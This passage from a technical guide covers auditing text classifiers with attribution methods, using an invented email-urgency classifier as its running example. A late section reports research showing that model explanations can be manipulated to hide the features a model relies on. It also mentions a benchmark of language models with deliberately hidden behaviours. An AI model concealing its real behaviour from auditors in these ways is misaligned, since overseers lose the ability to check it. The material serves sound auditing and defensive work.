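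As a check, they inserted only the activations along this route into a run with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the route accounts for much, but not all, of the shortcut. Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with the original actors.

Tracing shows how a shortcut works and can suggest a repair, but path patching still needs a suspected cue to swap. Eshuijs and colleagues also built an attribution method from the heads they found. It separated planted names from neutral ones better than Integrated Gradients, and it roughly matched or beat LIME, depending on the measure. They tested it on only one kind of shortcut in one type of model. Swapping a word is enough for an audit that only has to establish whether the classifier relies on that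 word.

### Comparing the costs

| Test | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Simple edit, such as deleting a word | two runs of the classifier per text; about 0.22 seconds per test in Chen and Besenk's study |
| Edit by a language model, with automatic checks | about 4.7 seconds per test in the same study |
| Full UNMASK run on MNLI | $9.54 in fees for language models, $6.89 of it for writing the edits |
| Path patching | at least one extra run per component and text, plus expertise |
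| Retraining without the cue | several complete fine-tuning runs |

Deletion works well for a single word like "forwarded", and the main effort is checking labels by hand. Language models are worth the extra resources when removing the feature means rewriting the sentence, as with overlap. UNMASK's edits can also be reused. Ravuru and Srivastava tested both classifiers on the same set, with three random seeds each.

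### When to retrain instead

Editing an email shows whether the existing classifier reacts to "forwarded", but not whether the word's presence in the training data caused the errors. Retraining the classifier on emails without the word tests this by showing whether the errors go away.

The gas company would delete "forwarded" from every training email in both classes and fine-tune again with the same settings. It would train several copies this way, using different random seeds, and several more on the unaltered emails. It should then compare the two groups on emails where the cue contradicts the label, which here are routine emails containing "forwarded". If the copies trained with the word mislabel about 70% of these emails and the copies trained without it mislabel 5%, the word caused most of the first group's errors.

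An auditor needs to train with several seeds because results can differ widely between runs. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that discourages it from learning what a small second model can predict from the patterns alone. On the HANS pairs where simple overlap points to the wrong answer, mean accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%.

Retraining is the better test when an edit can't isolate the feature. For example, lengthening an email adds content, and changing its tone may alter how urgent it sounds. Retraining is also better when a cue has many substitutes, provided the company removes them all. If it removes only "forwarded", the new classifier may learn "fwd" instead, and its unchanged error rate would make "forwarded" look harmless. If the company already intends to replace the classifier, retraining also tests the repair.

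For a classifier that is already sorting emails, editing the text is better than retraining, because a retrained copy is a different model and its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the one in use.

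## Reading and reporting an audit

Most people who depend on an audit didn't run it and must judge it from the written report. Three published audits show what to look for. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) supported most of their findings by changing the text. Aghababaei and colleagues, whose agency model appeared in the section on Integrated Gradients, also drew conclusions from lists of words alone. Tan and colleagues ran an intervention that tested only part of what they concluded.

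| | Question answering (2018) | Social psychology (2025) | Language-model failures (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained output | probability of the chosen answer or operation | agency score; class of a story | logit of the wrong token minus logit of a correct one |
| Method | Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | AttnLRP |
| Texts | questions about images, tables and passages | 802 appeals to readers; 336 stories of verbal aggression | failures on four benchmarks |
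| Intervention | adding, deleting and replacing question words | only deletion tests to choose the method | masking top-ranked tokens in 60 failures |

### Models that ignored most of the question

The 2018 audit was done before fine-tuned transformers were standard, and its image model processed questions with an LSTM. Its baseline was an empty question, with the image, table or passage left in place, so only the question's words received scores.

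The image model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. It still answered "very" when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical", and even when the question was how fast the bricks were speaking.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then tested the pattern on the whole validation set. They wrote phrases that add nothing to a question and put them in front of every question. Some phrases used words that often scored high, and others used words that scored low.

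| Phrase before the question | Words scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 61.1% |
| in not a lot of words | high | 35.5% |
| in not many words | high | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | high | 31.7% |
| tell me | low | 51.3% |
| answer this | low | 55.7% |
| answer this for me | low | 49.8% |

The low-scoring phrases work like control edits. They lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average, compared with 28 for the high-scoring phrases. Length doesn't explain the difference, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. The difference is good evidence that the scores identified words the model relied on too much.

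The model also kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question, but most of that accuracy came from the image, since the model kept 44.3% with no question at all. Replacing the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "tweet", gives better evidence that the model ignored important words. The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

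The table model answers a question by choosing operations to run on the table. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", one operation picked the first row, which worked because the table listed the nations by rank. Row order has no word score of its own, so the clue was the high score "gold" had for choosing this operation. On tables altered to test for such reliance, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

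The evidence for the passage model is weaker. Earlier researchers had tried to trick such models by adding misleading sentences to passages. Across 1,000 attempts, the trick failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. This is a correlation across existing sentences, although Mudrakarta and colleagues also give a few examples in which adding the missing word made the trick work.

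### Word lists without an intervention

Aghababaei and colleagues first compared their agency scores with human judgement. Volunteers wrote 802 short texts urging readers to act on a social issue, and the writers and other readers highlighted the most effective parts. Even when people highlighted few words, those words had more than 40% of the agency score of the same number of top-scoring words. Randomly chosen words had about 40% of the score of the highlighted ones.

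This comparison measures plausibility, so it can't show that the scores are faithful. It also leaves out the opposing scores, which the researchers set to zero. Readers may choose verbs and nouns over words such as "of", and Integrated Gradients may also give verbs and nouns higher scores, which would produce some agreement by itself.

In the second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 336 stories by women about verbal aggression. The labels included the aggressor's gender and how much shame or fear the writer felt. They deliberately overfitted the classifier because they wanted it to capture everything that distinguished the classes. They kept no test set and trained it until it labelled every story correctly, then listed the 20 highest-scoring words for each class.

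Most of the lists look sensible, with "boyfriend" and "brother" for male aggressors and "boss" and "supervisor" for acquaintances. The list for female aggressors also includes "obsess" and "charge". The researchers suggest that these verbs help the classifier tell a female aggressor from the victim, who is always a woman. That may be right, but a model with over a hundred million parameters can memorise 336 stories, and it may be using "obsess" only to identify one of them.

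Deleting "obsess" from the stories would show whether the classifier uses the word. Retraining on half the stories and testing on the other half would show whether what it learned applies to new stories. Without such tests, the lists are useful for suggesting words for a dictionary, as the researchers propose, but they are weak evidence about how people describe aggression in general.

### Explaining a language model's mistakes

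Tan and colleagues studied mistakes that Qwen3 models, a family of open language models, made in following instructions, solving mathematics problems, writing code and carrying out long tasks with tools. Only 17% to 41% of the failures had a clear pair of tokens to compare. Among 57 such cases from the three benchmarks with shorter prompts, the word scores did not explain 23. If a fifth of a benchmark's failures have such a pair and the scores explain 60% of those, the scores would explain about 12% of all its failures.

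Deciding whether a heat map explains a failure also takes judgement. Two researchers classified the cases separately and at first agreed on 47% to 71% of them, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their criteria, they agreed on 88% of 34 programming cases.

Their most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt had no negative score, which suggests that it didn't push the model away from writing one. In a larger model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

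To compare attribution methods, the researchers took 60 randomly chosen failures and masked each method's top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. On average, this took 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient. Both versions of LRP succeeded in every case, while the gradient failed in two. The researchers don't report how many tokens it would take if they were masked at random, so it's hard to say how good 1.7 is. The model may also switch to a different wrong token after masking.

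The test also provides little evidence about the main diagnosis, because it masks words with high scores, while the diagnosis is about words whose scores are too low. Deleting the ban on commas would be a more direct test. If the model ignores the ban, its preference for the comma should hardly change.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models corrected most of the smallest model's instruction-following errors, and that the scores for the instructions, the task and the answer so far became more negative. They interpret this as evidence of genuine improvement, but much of the change is automatic. The scores add up roughly to the wrong token's logit minus the correct token's, so they tend to be negative overall when a larger model prefers the correct token, whichever words it relies on.

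### Equally accurate models can use different words

In the UNMASK study, BERT and RoBERTa relied on different patterns even though they had the same training data. Copies of a single model fine-tuned with different random seeds can also differ, because the seed sets the order of the training texts, the initial weights of the new output layer, and which neurons dropout switches off at each step.

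Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much the training seed affects LRP explanations. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, or of its French relative CamemBERT, changing only the seed. They kept only the copies with about the same accuracy, and only the texts that all of these copies labelled the same way. For each text, they correlated each copy's word scores with the average scores of the other copies.

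When one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James", the correlation was close to 1. Replacing "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, lowered the correlation for texts in that class to about 0.7. Similarly, if the gas company's routine emails have no typical words of their own, it should expect the ranking for "routine" to vary more between copies than the ranking for "urgent".

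Even a correlation of 0.7 can be misleading. No word in those texts identified the class, yet the copies' scores agreed fairly well. The high-scoring words tended to be at the start or end of the sentence or next to the replaced word. The agreement may therefore come partly from a shared tendency to score certain positions highly, like the one in the experiments with random labels.

The scores also varied more when the models classified French press articles as news or opinion than when they classified scientific abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the two sets also differ in language and length.

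*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) likewise found that classifiers with different initial weights but equivalent behaviour produced different rankings. The paper treats this as evidence against the attribution methods, because equivalent models should get the same scores. But two models that agree on the test texts can still compute different functions, so the rankings may reflect real differences between the models.

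Other evidence suggests that seeds matter less. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that only 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens had an unstable order across five copies of DistilBERT fine-tuned on film reviews. This preliminary test used attention weights as scores, so it doesn't show how stable Integrated Gradients or LRP would be.

An auditor can tell whether the models or the scores are unstable by testing each copy with the same edits. The invented results below are for five copies of the email classifier, and include how much the "urgent" logit minus the "routine" logit drops when "forwarded" is missing.

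| Copy | Accuracy | Rank of "forwarded" | Mean drop after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 96.2% | 1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 96.0% | 14 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 9 | 1.4 |

Copy 4 hardly uses the word, so the word's low rank is correct. Copy 5 does use it, but the attribution method missed this. The company might want to deploy copy 4, which is just as accurate and probably safer if the phone system changes.

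The number of seeds an audit needs depends on its claim. To describe a classifier already in use, the auditor has to test that copy, and copies fine-tuned with other seeds add little. A claim about the training emails or about BERT in general needs several copies. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) averages scores over many copies of a French press classifier to get one list of words, which includes "Thursday" and "indicated" for news and "imagine" for opinion. Such an average describes the copies as a group, but it can hide a word that only a few of them use.

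Feature rankings can differ even more between different kinds of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made identical predictions on tabular data. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs, mostly because the two models were of different kinds, such as a decision-tree model and a linear one. An auditor therefore shouldn't use a simpler model's word rankings to explain a transformer, even if both models make the same predictions.

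### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Sometimes a model's developer wants the audit to find nothing. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer can alter a model so that gradient-based explanations highlight harmless words while the predictions stay nearly the same. Their altered BERT classifiers gave the same label as the originals for 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs.

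After the change, gradient times input ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of the film-review sentences, up from 8.3%. A classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians, and had been trained to be strongly biased by gender, was also altered. Its scores for pronouns such as "she" fell from above the average for all words to less than half that average.

Integrated Gradients resisted the manipulation best. The first word ranked highest in 2.8% of the film-review sentences, compared with 2.2% for the original model, but a stronger version of the manipulation raised this to 47.8%. The study didn't test LRP, which may also be vulnerable because it can be computed as a modified form of gradient times input.

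Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Deleting words is especially valuable because it needs only the model's outputs, which this kind of manipulation leaves almost unchanged. An outside auditor should run such tests on texts the developer hasn't seen, and shouldn't accept the developer's heat maps. If the auditor can also retrain the model from the developer's data and code, it would be suspicious if the two models' rankings differed far more than rankings normally differ between seeds.

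Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and compared 13 sets of auditing tools on them. None of those tools assigns scores to input tokens, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether attribution helps auditors find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

### A reporting checklist for text

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every attribution study should report. They present the list as a proposal rather than an accepted standard, and their examples are a credit-risk model and an image classifier. The table adapts the items to text, using invented entries for an Integrated Gradients audit of the email classifier.

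| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | model, training data, explained output, one text or many | BERT fine-tuned on 10,000 emails; "urgent" logit minus "routine" logit; averages over 2,000 test emails |
| 2. Features and display | how tokens became words; any scaling or hidden scores | token scores added with their signs; special tokens left out, with 12% of the total absolute score |
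| 3. Baseline | the reference input and the model's output for it | mask token for every word; output 0.3 |
| 4. Meaning of absence | what replaces a missing word | mask token for attribution; plain deletion in tests |
| 5. Path or sampling | path and number of steps, or how the method samples changed texts | straight line, 100 steps |
| 6. Guarantees | which mathematical properties hold and which don't | completeness holds; a score need not equal the effect of deletion |
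| 7. Approximation and chance | numerical error, random seeds, uncertainty | median completeness gap 2%; bootstrap intervals for the top 20 words |
| 8. Sanity check | whether scores change when the weights or labels are random | absolute scores correlate at 0.2 with those of a randomized model |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | at least one measure of each | found 90% of planted shortcuts; 17 of the top 20 words the same with a second seed |
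| 10. Known weaknesses | ways the method could fail on this task | may split credit between "forwarded" and "fwd"; no score for length or missing words |

A report of an LRP audit should name the software and the rule used for each kind of layer, because two programs can give different scores for the same model. LRP has no baseline or path to report.

The checklist covers the computation of the scores thoroughly but the conclusion in less detail. A report on a text audit should also state how the auditor chose the texts and how many they discarded. These details would have mattered a great deal for the study of language-model failures, where most failures dropped out before the analysis. The report should include the number of training seeds and the results of any edits, including control edits.

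### Matching the wording to the evidence

Sarpong and Commey list claims from published studies that attribution scores alone can't support. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. A third is that one feature matters more than another to the phenomenon being predicted, rather than just to the classifier. Even if the email classifier relies on "forwarded", forwarded emails are not necessarily more urgent.

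The following sentences go about as far as each kind of evidence allows.

| Evidence | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| One method on one text | "Integrated Gradients with a mask-token baseline gives *forwarded* the highest score in this email." |
| Ranking over a corpus | "In the 2,000 test emails, *forwarded* has the highest mean score for *urgent* over *routine*." |
| Agreement between tested methods | "Two methods that found most planted shortcuts in a similar classifier both rank *forwarded* first, so we should test it next." |
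| Counterfactual test with controls | "Deleting *forwarded* lowers the explained output by 1.6 more than deleting a control word. The classifier relies on the word in emails like these." |

Only the last of these uses the words "relies on". Agreement between methods isn't enough for that, because they can share an error.

Suppose the auditor has done the counterfactual test on 100 urgent emails and writes, "The model labels emails as urgent because they contain *forwarded*, not because they describe an emergency." This claim goes beyond the evidence. Of the 400 urgent test emails, 50 don't contain the word, so it can't explain their labels. The auditor didn't delete the descriptions of emergencies to see whether the classifier uses them too. And "the model" could mean the copy the company uses or any BERT classifier trained on these emails.

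A more accurate version is longer:

"In the classifier now in use, deleting *forwarded* from 100 urgent emails lowered the *urgent* logit relative to the *routine* logit. The average drop was 1.6 greater than when we deleted a control word (95% interval 1.5 to 1.7), and nine emails changed from urgent to routine. The classifier relies on the word in emails like these, but still labels most of them urgent when the word is deleted. We have not tested how much it relies on descriptions of emergencies."
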